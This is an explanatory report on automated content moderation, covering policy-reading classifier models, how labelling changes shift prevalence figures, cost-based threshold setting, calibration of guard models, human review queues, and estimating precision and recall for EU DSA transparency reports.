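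OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to match the reference labels for all of them. The larger safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 and 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-reading models, which are too slow and costly to run easily on all of a platform's content. The company uses smaller, faster models to choose which content the policy-reading models check.

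Majumdar and colleagues found that models, like the people in Röttger's control group, needed more than a short definition. They first gave the models Bluesky's 242 words of label definitions, then added the reasons behind the rules, and then detailed rules on what counts and what is exempt. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%.

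A model trained to follow policies did not necessarily follow this one well. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral trained to apply whatever policy it receives, flagged 34% of the random posts, while a general-purpose Mistral model flagged 10%. Where two of the better models disagreed, two of the researchers independently judged which was right, and their agreement with each other was only 0.27. In one analysis, neither of those two models cited about 40% of the policy's 177 rules to support any decision.

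Such models need fewer labelled posts for training, but a platform still needs labelled posts for testing, especially borderline ones. The policy text becomes the label standard, so an unclear clause can affect millions of posts on the day it takes effect. A team should therefore keep every version of the text and test each change on the same posts before using it.

Software can now help write the policy too. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts moderation rules from a short human description of the subject. In several areas, models using its drafts performed about as well as models using rules written by experts. The team still has to specify which errors matter most to its platform, because a draft compiled from the web cannot settle that. Other developers still build the policy into the model. *Iris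 Content Guard* (2026) describes a model that receives no policy when it makes a decision, so changing its rules would normally require more training.

Meta is also moving its enforcement to large language models. In December 2025 it said that, in one test, these models had detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than both its existing software and its human reviewers. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, sees real benefits in the move but warns in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that these models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

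### When better labelling makes a platform look worse

Prevalence estimates are based on labelled samples, so they rise when labellers get better at recognizing violations, even if users see the same content as before.

Meta has several times explained higher figures for violating content by changes in how its reviewers work. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), it attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better labeller training and said that the platform did not have more violating content. A year later, Meta gave changes in reviewer training and workflow as the main reason for higher figures for nudity and graphic content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the same kind of change made nudity on Instagram appear to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025.

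A company has an obvious interest in explaining an increase this way, but in doing so it also admits that its earlier estimate was too low. If the retrained reviewers were right and nothing else had changed, that estimate had missed about a third of the nudity users were seeing.

The next change could push the figures in the other direction. In the same March 2026 report, Meta said that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. In the following report, Meta said that nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and credited language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If Meta also began measuring with AI in that period, some of the fall may come from the new method. If similar models both remove posts and count what remains, any kind of post they fail to recognize would also be missing from both figures.

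A platform can separate real changes in prevalence from changes in labelling by having the old and new labellers, human or machine, label the same sample, and by publishing both results. Without that comparison, a team whose success depends on low prevalence has a reason not to train its labellers better.

### Prevalence beside surveys of users

Prevalence measures only how often people see content that breaks a platform's policy. In 2021 Instagram asked a random sample of users about 22 problems to learn about bad experiences more broadly. In slides that later became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) explained that an existing survey focused on policy violations, but users also had bad experiences for other reasons. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the number of respondents at almost 240,000.

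Each respondent answered questions about five of the 22 problems, chosen at random, and 51.6% said that at least one had happened to them in the previous seven days. The 51.6% figure is a poor measure of harm because the problems included seeing too many advertisements and the app crashing. The answers to individual questions are more useful. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had reported unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. The researchers first put this figure at 24.4% and later revised it, so survey results also depend on method. Claims Journal (2026), in a Reuters story on a court filing, reports that nearly one in five users of that age had seen nudity or sexual images they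 did not want to see.

These percentages are shares of people, while a prevalence of around 0.1% is a share of views, so the two can be consistent. If 0.1% of views showed nudity and those views were spread evenly, a user who saw 1,000 posts in a week would have a 63% chance of seeing nudity at least once.

The rest of the difference comes from the label standard. Bejar testified that well over 90% of the problems people reported to Facebook when he worked there broke no policy. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to outsiders. For example, someone might post a photograph of a party so that a classmate who wasn't invited would see it. No model that scores posts one at a time will recognize that as bullying, and a stricter policy wouldn't help much. Bejar's team had more success by asking teenagers what had happened and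 how they felt, and then offering help. Some harm also happens outside public posts. According to Instagram's respondents, 69% of unwanted sexual advances happened in direct messages.

Other content falls between a clear violation and a private hurt. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes internal Meta research in which teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw significantly more posts that judged body types or showed disordered eating. This is an association, and the posts may not have caused the feelings. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* adds that Meta's existing tools, built to catch violations, missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta's researchers were not surprised,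 because the company had only recently started building a model for such content.

Shepparton News reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone responded that the nudity figure came from a survey of users about their experiences, not from a review of the posts themselves. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". In an earlier statement quoted by Malwarebytes, the company said surveys like these had led it to create new features.

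Stone's description is accurate, so the survey can't be used to calculate how many posts broke Instagram's rules. People also forget, and they differ over what counts as an unwanted image or an insult. But a platform that says it wants to keep its users from receiving threats should not ignore how many of them say they do. For that purpose, policy labels approximate what users experience, and the platform can use the survey to check them.

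A platform can compare survey responses with its policy by asking respondents who report a threat to point out the message, if they are willing, and having trained labellers judge it under the policy. If most of those messages break the rule, the model or its threshold is missing them. If most do not, the team should reconsider the rule or whether removing posts is the right remedy.

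## Choosing the threshold

A team with good labels and a purpose statement knows which posts count as violating and which errors it minds most, but it still has to choose the score at which the system acts. If the team can say how many times worse one type of error is than the other, it can work out that score with a short calculation.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a post is violating, C_FP the cost of a wrongful removal and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the platform removes the post, it makes an error only when the post is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Removal is the better choice when

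(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives the rule. Remove the post when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times worse than a wrongful removal, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, and the platform removes some posts that are probably harmless. The threshold is 0.9 if a wrongful removal is nine times worse, and 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad.

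*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general form of the rule in which correct decisions can also have costs. The costs need not be in money, and only their ratio affects the threshold. For example, a team that considers missing a threat four times as bad as removing a joke would set the threshold at 0.2. A fine for missing illegal posts would add to C_FN.

The costs of a miss and a wrongful removal have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticizes a loan dataset that charges a bank 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and nothing for a correct decision. Those figures contradict each other, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. A platform makes a similar mistake if it counts the victim's distress as the cost of a miss but only the staff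 time for an appeal as the cost of a wrongful removal. This leaves out the poster's loss, so the threshold comes out too low.

The harm from a mistake can also vary from item to item. In Elkan's example of card payments, wrongly refusing a payment costs the bank about $20 in annoyance whatever its size, while approving a fraud costs the full amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%. But a large audience for a post increases both the harm of missing a threat and the loss from removing a harmless post. If both grow in proportion, the threshold doesn't change.

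### How well calibrated moderation models are

The rule applies to probabilities, but a model's score may not be a probability. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a team can use the cost ratio directly as its threshold only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. Suppose a team thinks a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss and sets its threshold at 0.9, but only 60% of the posts that score 0.9 are violating. By removing posts with that score, the platform acts as if a wrongful removal were only 1.5 times as bad as a miss.

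Researchers usually measure this problem with expected calibration error. They group a model's decisions by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct decisions, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applied this measure to guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe, and found them overconfident.

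*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models and guard models on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, by an average of 13 to 37 percentage points. These are small open models, well behind the strongest current ones, but the results show that calibration has little to do with catching harm. OLMo-2-7B had one of the smallest gaps between confidence and accuracy, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap and missed only 8%, but only because it flagged almost everything, including 85% of the harmless items.

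Much of the overconfidence was easy to correct. Hu divided the logarithm of each model's odds by a single number, called a temperature, fitted on labelled examples. This reduced the calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. The best temperature for Llama was 9, which turns a confidence of 99% into about 62%. The correction doesn't change the order in which a model ranks posts, so it can't fix errors such as ranking a veiled threat below a joke.

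It also holds only for posts like those in the sample. Half of Hu's items were harmful, a far higher share than on a live platform. In Hu's test, the commercial model gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones. At those error rates, on a platform where 0.5% of posts break the rules, removing everything the model flagged would do more harm than removing nothing unless a miss were at least 15 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The false-alarm rate on a live platform would probably be lower, because some of the benchmarks include harmless items written to look harmful.

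Some models leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only model had a calibration error of 4.3%, which adjusting a single temperature parameter reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and when limited to flagging 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall. Good classification doesn't guarantee reliable scores. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two of the guard models that classified best, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence scores than a new model built to estimate probabilities differently.

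The same confidence score can also correspond to different levels of accuracy on different tasks. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev, a model that reads text like a language model but returns a choice and a confidence value instead of prose. Among decisions with a confidence of at least 0.8, Jev was right on 94.3% of Bluesky posts, but on 67.6% of Reddit comments when it had to identify which community rule, if any, each had broken.

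When a model's scores are unreliable but still rank posts well, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. A platform that wants to remove posts that are at least 90% likely to violate its rules can label a few hundred live posts in each score range, then set the threshold at the score where nine in ten are violations.

### An invented example with two settings

In this invented example, a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 50,000 violate its rules. Of these, 40,000 are blatant violations, such as nude photographs, and 10,000 are borderline, such as veiled threats. Each borderline post does 50 times as much harm as a blatant one. The team can run its model at either of two thresholds.

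| | Setting A (high threshold) | Setting B (lower threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant posts caught | 36,000 | 38,000 |
| Borderline posts caught | 500 | 6,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 995 | 9,950 |
| Precision | 97.3% | 81.6% |
| Recall | 73% | 88% |
| Share of harm stopped | 11.3% | 62.6% |

In the last row, a blatant post counts as 1 unit of harm and a borderline post as 50. All the violating posts together do 540,000 units of harm, of which Setting A stops 36,000 + 25,000 = 61,000 and Setting B stops 38,000 + 300,000 = 338,000.

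Setting A scores better on several common measures, including precision and total errors (14,495 against 15,950). A team that counted every error equally would choose it, and so would a team that mainly wanted to show a regulator that it removes obvious violations with few mistakes. But it leaves up 95% of the veiled threats, which do most of the harm.

Moving from Setting A to Setting B stops another 277,000 units of harm but causes 8,955 more wrongful removals. Setting B is therefore better unless a wrongful removal is more than 31 times as bad as missing one blatant post. But if the platform applied the sample purpose statement's 5% limit on wrong automatic removals, it could not use Setting B, because 18.4% of that setting's removals are wrong.

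That limit is an average over all removals, while the cost rule concerns the least certain ones. Setting B's precision of 81.6% combines the posts that A would also remove, nearly all of them violating, with the posts that only B removes. Of the 16,455 posts that only B removes, 2,000 are blatant violations, 5,500 are borderline violations and 8,955 break no rule, so only 45.6% are violating. Removing one of these posts is about as likely to be wrong as right, but the harm at stake is large.

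### Sending uncertain posts to reviewers

The platform can instead automatically remove posts above Setting A's threshold and send the 16,455 posts between the two thresholds to human reviewers. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the platform would stop 62.6% of harm, as in Setting B, and wrongly remove only 995 posts, as in Setting A. Even if reviewers misjudged one post in ten, it would stop 57.5% of the harm, with a precision of 95.8%.

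Winder and colleagues found that most platforms they interviewed have an "unsure" category like this between the two clear answers, and send its contents to manual review. They also point out that a company could abuse the category by widening it until its model made almost no mistakes on the remaining content, then claiming near-perfect moderation. In practice, there are too few moderators to review that much content.

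The cost rule can include reviewers' time. If a review costs r and always gives the right answer, the platform should send a post to a reviewer when r is less than the expected cost of deciding automatically, which is the smaller of p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP. If both errors cost 1 and a review costs 0.1, the platform should review posts with p between 0.1 and 0.9. If a review costs 0.3, the range narrows to between 0.3 and 0.7.

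Most platforms have a fixed number of reviewers, so each review makes another post wait longer or go unreviewed. At two minutes each, the 16,455 posts in the example would take about 550 hours a day, or about 90 people each working six productive hours. If the platform can review only 10,000 posts a day, it has to raise the lower threshold until no more than 10,000 fall in the band. Otherwise, the queue grows by 6,455 posts a day and holds four and a half days of work within a week.

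Waiting times can rise sharply before reviewers reach that point. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its review queues. In one example, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas would raise the total work by about 3% and the share of time that reviewers are busy from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average wait would rise from 189 seconds to 1,343. If a lower threshold keeps reviewers busy almost all the time, a small increase in work can therefore cause much longer waits.

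When reviewers have limited time, the order of the queue matters as much as its length. Sorting by probability alone would put the nude photographs first, even though a post with a 90% chance of being a blatant violation has an expected harm of only 0.9 in the example, whereas one with a 20% chance of being a veiled threat has an expected harm of 10. Meta says its queue order already accounts for severity and spread. Facebook's simulator uses a measure called review value, which also accounts for how long the review will take.

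Reviewing the least confident decisions also helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In Hu's test, the model kept the half of the items it was more confident about, and the rest went to people. This cut the error rate on the automated half from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, the best open model, but the rate for OLMo was still 24.7%. Many of OLMo's errors were harmful posts that it confidently judged safe, so no reviewer would see them.

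While a post waits for review, the platform can reduce its reach. Under the sample purpose statement, up to 30% of the posts treated this way could be harmless. In the invented example, 54% would be harmless, so the team would have to narrow the band, improve the model or admit that its limit was unrealistic.

### Separate thresholds for each harm, language and action

The two kinds of post in the example need different thresholds. If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as missing a blatant post, the rule gives blatant posts a threshold of 10 / 11, or 0.91. A veiled threat does 50 times as much harm as a blatant post, so its threshold is 10 / 60, or 0.17. The platform can apply both thresholds only if it has a separate score for each kind of violation.

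Many commercial services sell scores that answer narrow questions about an image, such as whether it shows a minor, a rude gesture or a weapon. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Lew and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that searches for the combination of thresholds on these scores that best matches a given policy. When the policy changes, or differs between countries, the platform can search again without relabelling its training data or retraining the model.

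Languages need separate thresholds for a different reason. The harm of a threat doesn't depend on its language, but the meaning of a score may. Suppose 90% of English posts that score 0.9 are violating, but only 60% of Bangla posts are. A shared threshold that removes posts with that score would wrongly remove 10 of every 100 in English and 40 of every 100 in Bangla. The platform should calibrate the scores in each language and then apply the same cost ratio to all of them. A higher threshold in Bangla avoids the extra wrongful removals but misses more violating posts, which only a better model or more Bangla-speaking reviewers can fix.

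Actions differ in how much harm they prevent and how much damage they do when wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that missing a threat costs 1 and wrongly removing a post also costs 1. If removal were the only option, the threshold would be 0.5. Now suppose that the platform can also reduce a post's reach, which prevents three-quarters of the harm and costs only 0.1 when the post is harmless. The same arithmetic then gives two thresholds:

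- Below 0.12, the platform leaves the post alone.
- Between 0.12 and 0.78, it reduces the post's reach.
- Above 0.78, it removes the post.

With the milder option available, the platform acts on many more posts but removes fewer. This supports Douek's argument for choosing the least restrictive measure that works. It also means a team should list the alternatives to removal before setting its removal threshold.

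### Why thresholds go stale

A threshold that suits one month's posts may not suit the next month's. The people Winder and colleagues interviewed blamed changes in user behaviour for most model failures, and said that what people post closely follows the news. Spam changes faster than other violations because spammers quickly learn to evade the filter. Some companies retrain their models every hour and others once a year.

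*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a safety model trained on posts of which 20% were unsafe, then used after that share has risen to 35%. The model's scores are now too low, the opposite of the error caused by balanced training data. A post that scores 0.8 has about a 90% chance of being unsafe. A platform that wants to act on posts with at least a 90% chance of being unsafe should therefore lower its threshold from 0.9 to about 0.81, even though the consequences of its mistakes haven't changed.

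The guide cites research in which as few as 50 labelled examples recovered most of the lost calibration. A platform has to draw those examples heavily from posts with high scores and correct for that oversampling in its calculation, because if 0.5% of posts break the rules, 50 posts picked at random will usually contain no violations.

New kinds of content can disrupt a review band even more than a change in the base rate. In a test reported in *UniGuard* (2026), researchers set a confidence threshold so that a model would decide at least 80% of cases automatically and pass the rest to people or a stronger model. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, the model without special calibration training decided only 34% to 42% of cases. A platform with enough reviewers for a fifth of its cases would have had to review about three-fifths.

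A platform also cannot always rely on a second model to detect the problem. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guard model's decision is correct. On unfamiliar data, even the best pairing's estimates differed from the actual rate of correct decisions by about 20 points on average. The estimates still ranked decisions well, so they could help order a review queue, but they were too inaccurate to use as the probabilities in the cost rule.

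### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Several recent proposals replace a fixed threshold with one that changes automatically. Depending on the proposal, the threshold may respond to a limit on errors, a change in content, a full review queue or the state of the whole platform.

*ConformalGuard* (2026), a system built for phishing emails, starts from a declared limit on false alarms. It ranks each new email's score against the scores of known legitimate emails and acts only if the new score is more suspicious than nearly all of them. If the limit is 0.1%, it acts only on scores that no more than about one legitimate email in 1,000 would reach. It doesn't need calibrated probabilities because it uses only the order of the scores.

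The limit caps the share of harmless items that are removed, not the share of removals that are wrong, so many removals can be wrong even when the limit sounds strict. Setting B, for example, wrongly removes only 0.1% of harmless posts. The guarantee also weakens as content changes. If the mix of legitimate emails shifts by 1% on the measure the researchers use, the 0.1% limit could rise to 1.1%. On the invented platform, that would allow up to 109,450 wrongful removals a day instead of 9,950.

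*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate threshold for each known kind of content. It tests possible thresholds from strict to lenient on labelled examples and uses the last one that keeps the error rate under a set limit with 90% confidence. When it detects unfamiliar content, or a general change in the stream, it switches to its strictest setting and decides fewer cases itself. This is sensible for each post, but it leaves more cases for reviewers. On a platform, the switch would probably happen during a riot or an election, when reviewers are already busy.

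Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, account for limited reviewer capacity when choosing which posts to review. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Under their rule, the system sends a post to review only if the expected loss from deciding it automatically is greater than the delay that reviewing it would cause to other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the review band narrows as the queue grows. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue.

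Lykouris and Weng also found that when a model learns only from reviewed posts and reviewers never see posts below the lower threshold, its errors on them go uncorrected. Their system therefore sometimes sends a post for review because the label would improve later decisions, even when the post alone wouldn't justify a review. A platform that wants to catch veiled threats needs something like this, since the threats its model fails to recognize are likely to have low scores.

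In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) propose adjusting moderation to the condition of the whole platform, much as a thermostat adjusts heating. The system repeatedly measures harmfulness, user activity and engagement, compares them with targets, and chooses actions that should bring them closer to those targets. They tested this in a simulation of 10,000 users over 100 time steps, in which a moderator could leave each post alone, warn its author, reduce its reach, remove it or ban the author.

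One strategy removed every post with a harmfulness score above 0.7. Another lowered that threshold by 0.02 for every 10% by which the platform's total harmfulness exceeded its target. A third matched the severity of the action to the severity of the post. The two control strategies could use every action and take account of all three targets. One mainly predicted the effects of each action. The other, a PID controller, also responded to how far the platform was from its targets, for how long, and whether the gap was growing. The table gives the total loss for each strategy, which measures how far the platform ended up from its targets and adds a penalty for actions out of proportion to the post. A lower loss is better.

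| Strategy | Normal conditions | Temporary surge in harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.621 | 1.565 |
| Removal above a fixed threshold | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Removal above an adaptive threshold | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| Action matched to severity | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predictive controller | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| PID controller | 0.065 | 0.661 |

Adjusting the threshold helped slightly in normal conditions and hurt slightly during the surge. The choice of actions mattered much more. Both controllers used milder measures than the strategy that matched actions to severity. That strategy banned many users during the surge, and a ban permanently ended a user's activity.

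These results depend heavily on how the researchers built the simulation. Every simulated moderator sees exactly how harmful each post is, so none mistakes a harmless post for a threat. On a real platform, lowering the threshold during a surge would also remove more posts by people reporting or condemning the violence. The targets for activity and engagement equal their levels without any moderation, so removing even the worst post counts as a loss. This helps explain why removing posts above a fixed threshold scored worse than doing nothing. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation simplifies real platforms and cannot show what platforms ought to aim for.

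An adaptive threshold can also be unfair. The same joke might stay up on Monday and come down on Thursday because other users posted more threats in between. A platform can limit this problem by adjusting only the thresholds for reach and review, and keeping the removal threshold fixed and public.

### Whether the weights are arbitrary

All these methods require someone to judge how bad each error is. Nobody can measure whether a veiled threat does 20, 50 or 200 times as much harm as a nude photograph. A critic might say that the cost rule only makes a guess look like mathematics, and that a company could choose weights to justify whatever threshold it already wanted.

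A team that refuses to choose weights for the two kinds of error still has to choose a threshold, and any threshold implies a ratio between those weights. Bluesky's published rules apply the self-harm label at a score of 0.96. If Hive's scores are well calibrated, that threshold makes sense only if wrongly labelling a picture is 24 times as bad as missing one that shows self-harm. Bluesky may not have intended this ratio. It may have chosen 0.96 because the results looked reasonable, or because the scores are overconfident and the real probability is lower. Either way, the company can check the implied ratio.

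The weights also don't have to be exact. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes the observation that someone choosing between two classifiers may only need to know which side of a crossing point the true cost ratio is on. In the invented example, if a wrongful removal is as bad as missing one blatant post, Setting B is better whenever a borderline post does more than about 1.3 times the harm of a blatant one. If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad, the crossing point is about 16, so people who disagree about whether the figure is 20 or 200 can still agree on Setting B.

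The critic is right that this reply shows only that weights are unavoidable, not that a company's weights are fair. The people affected by the errors rarely help set the weights. Someone who receives threats and someone whose dialect the model often misreads would probably choose different ones. A platform can ask both groups, publish the range of answers and show which thresholds remain preferable across that range. If the answers fall on opposite sides of a crossing point, the calculation can't settle which threshold to use, and the platform should explain which group's errors it has decided to accept.

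## Measuring errors, and what platforms report to the EU

Unlike the team in the invented example, a real team doesn't know exactly how many veiled threats each threshold misses, because nobody has read the millions of posts it left up. It has to estimate its errors from samples, and estimating recall takes far more work than estimating precision.

### Estimating precision

To estimate precision, a team draws a random sample of removed posts, asks trained reviewers to judge each one again and calculates the share that broke the rule. Under Setting A, the high threshold, the invented platform removes about 37,500 posts a day, and 97.3% of them break the rule. If reviewers checked a random 1,000 of those removals, the estimate would fall within one percentage point of the true figure about 19 times in 20.

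Wei and colleagues consider precision statistically easy to measure, but they find it hard to judge whether each removal was correct because many wrongful removals are borderline cases. If the standard is the platform's own policy, reviewers need a lot of training, and the guidelines keep changing. If the standard is the law, the team may need a lawyer, and some posts may have no settled answer until a court rules on them.

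### Estimating recall

Recall also depends on the misses, which are scattered among all the posts the platform left up. Setting A misses 13,500 violating posts a day among almost 10 million, or about one in 740. A random sample of 1,000 of the posts left up would probably contain one or two misses. About a quarter of such samples would contain none, and the team might conclude that its system had missed nothing.

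The number of posts to label, n, depends on the share of the remaining posts that are violating, p, and on the margin of error the team will accept, e, as a fraction of p:

n ≈ 3.84 × (1 − p) / (p × e²)

The 3.84 comes from requiring the estimate to fall within the margin 19 times in 20. For Setting A and a margin of 20%, n is about 71,000. If the true recall is 73%, the team's estimate would then usually fall between 69% and 77%. Halving the margin quadruples n.

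Wei and colleagues report that a margin of 20% takes about 9,500 labels if 1% of the remaining posts are violating, and about 96,000 if 0.1% are. Their annotator labelled about 600 short comments an hour, so 96,000 would take 160 hours. Judging whether a reply deep in a thread is a threat takes longer. The largest platforms must also break down their accuracy indicators by each of the 24 official EU languages. At 71,000 posts per language, they would need to label 1.7 million posts.

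### Sampling where misses are likely

Wei and colleagues reduce the cost with stratified sampling, which means dividing the posts into groups and sampling each group separately. A classifier scores every post that the platform left up, and the team sorts the posts into groups by score. It then labels proportionally more posts in the groups where it expects violations. Here is an invented case with 100,000 posts and two groups:

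| | High-scoring posts | Low-scoring posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts left up | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Posts labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violating posts found | 100 | 1 |
| Estimated misses | 1,000 | 90 |

Labellers found violations in 10% of the high-scoring sample, which suggests 1,000 misses in that group, and in 0.1% of the low-scoring sample, which suggests 90. The total is 1,090, or 1.09% of the posts left up. The team must scale up each group separately, because pooling the samples would give 101 violations in 2,000 posts, or 5%, which is nearly five times too high. A plain random sample would need about 6,300 labels to be as reliable as these 2,000.

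The best way to divide the labels is in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, the square root of p × (1 − p). In the invented case, this gives 3,000 for the high-scoring group and about 2,850 for the other, so an equal split is close to ideal. The team doesn't know p in advance, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample from each group and use it to divide the remaining labels.

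A bad classifier does not bias the estimate, because people make every final judgement, but it sorts the posts poorly, so the team needs more labels. If another model did the labelling, its mistakes would enter the estimate.

Labelling the low-scoring group is still important. In the invented example, finding three violations there instead of one would raise the estimated misses from 1,090 to 1,270. A classifier that doesn't recognize veiled threats will give most of them low scores, so a team that labelled only high-scoring posts to save money would leave those threats out of its recall figure.

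### The simulation and the Reddit study

Wei and colleagues tested the method on the news comments they had moderated with their ten-keyword filter. People had already labelled all the comments, so the researchers could make the estimate from a sample of the labels and compare it with the figure from the full set. Of the comments the filter left up, 4.1% were toxic.

Random sampling needed 2,247 labels to estimate that share within 20%. That estimate put the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. The researchers used RoBERTa, a small language model trained on 11,000 comments, to sort the comments into eight equal groups, and took 50 pilot labels from each. This reduced the number of labels needed to about 940. Even a crude model based only on single words reduced it to about 1,240.

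Other choices saved much less. The worst did no better than random sampling, and using too many groups wasted effort because each group needed its own pilot labels. With perfect advance knowledge of how to group the comments and divide the labels, RoBERTa would have needed only 578 labels.

The researchers then estimated the share of personal attacks that moderators removed (recall) in six Reddit communities. They labelled 400 comments per community from a December 2022 data release. The estimates were 10% in r/politics, 13% in r/AskReddit, 15% in r/wow, 18% in r/pcmasterrace, 41% in r/sex and 84% in r/legaladvice. In r/politics, whose rules forbid personal attacks, 7% of the comments still visible were attacks.

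These figures are upper limits because the researchers could not read the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly removed personal attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice remove many comments for being off topic, which probably explains much of that subreddit's 84%. The figures also combine removals by people and by software, while the DSA requires accuracy figures only for automated moderation.

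The researchers' margins of error also look too narrow. They put recall for r/politics between 9.2% and 10.7%, but they had 400 labels, and by their own calculation they needed more than 1,000 to estimate the share of attacks within 20%. A range of about 8% to 14% is more realistic. Even at 14%, moderators would have left up six of every seven attacks, so the finding that recall was very low still holds.

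### Whether "accuracy" in the DSA means precision and recall

The DSA doesn't define the "accuracy" that platforms must report. Wei and colleagues argue on both legal and statistical grounds that the word should be read as precision and recall.

To interpret "accuracy" in the DSA, Wei and colleagues begin with the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, because lawyers often interpret a term in one EU law by looking at how related laws use it. The proposal required high-risk AI systems to have a level of accuracy appropriate to their intended purpose. It drew on guidelines from an EU expert group, which warned in a footnote that accuracy may not be the best measure for every application and mentioned false positives, false negatives and the F1 score. Wei and colleagues conclude that the term can mean whichever measure suits content moderation.

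Wei and colleagues base their choice of measure on the rights in the EU Charter that the DSA must balance. Removing a lawful post interferes with freedom of expression, and precision measures how often that happens. Leaving hateful posts up undermines the right to non-discrimination, and recall measures how much of that content the platform catches. Companies also have a freedom to conduct business, so a regulator cannot demand unlimited labelling. Stratified sampling makes recall cheaper to report, which supports the legal case for requiring it. Wei and colleagues advise against reporting only F1, because a single score can hide whether a platform removes too much or too little.

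The comparison with the AI Act is the weaker part of the argument. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) analysed the Act as adopted in 2024 and found that measuring accuracy under it also depends on value judgements, such as which errors to prioritize and who should bear the risks. The Act is evidence that "accuracy" is open to interpretation, but it doesn't settle what the word means for a social network.

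The argument from rights also has a gap, because the right to non-discrimination covers hate speech well but has little to do with scams or posts that encourage self-harm. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* links recall to people's broader right to a safe online experience, which covers those harms as well. With that change, the argument is convincing, because a report should let outsiders see whether moderation works, and they cannot see that from a test that a system doing nothing would pass.

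Besides choosing measures, a platform must decide whether to judge posts against the law or against its own terms, and whether to estimate recall over everything visible on the service or only over posts that users have reported as illegal. Wei and colleagues consider both sets of posts reasonable, but the two sets suit different purposes. A platform that mainly wants to show a regulator that it handles complaints would choose reported posts. Its recall could then be high even if it missed nearly every veiled threat that nobody reported.

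### What the EU templates require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made reporting more uniform by requiring platforms to use standard templates from July 2025. Platforms must publish each report within two months of the end of the period it covers and keep it public for at least five years. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months. Others report once a year. Their first full year under the templates is 2026, so those reports are due by the end of February 2027.

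In the templates' section on automated moderation, platforms must report its accuracy, precision and recall, both overall and for each of the 24 official EU languages. A separate text template covers the European Commission's questions about how the automation works, its precise purposes and its safeguards.

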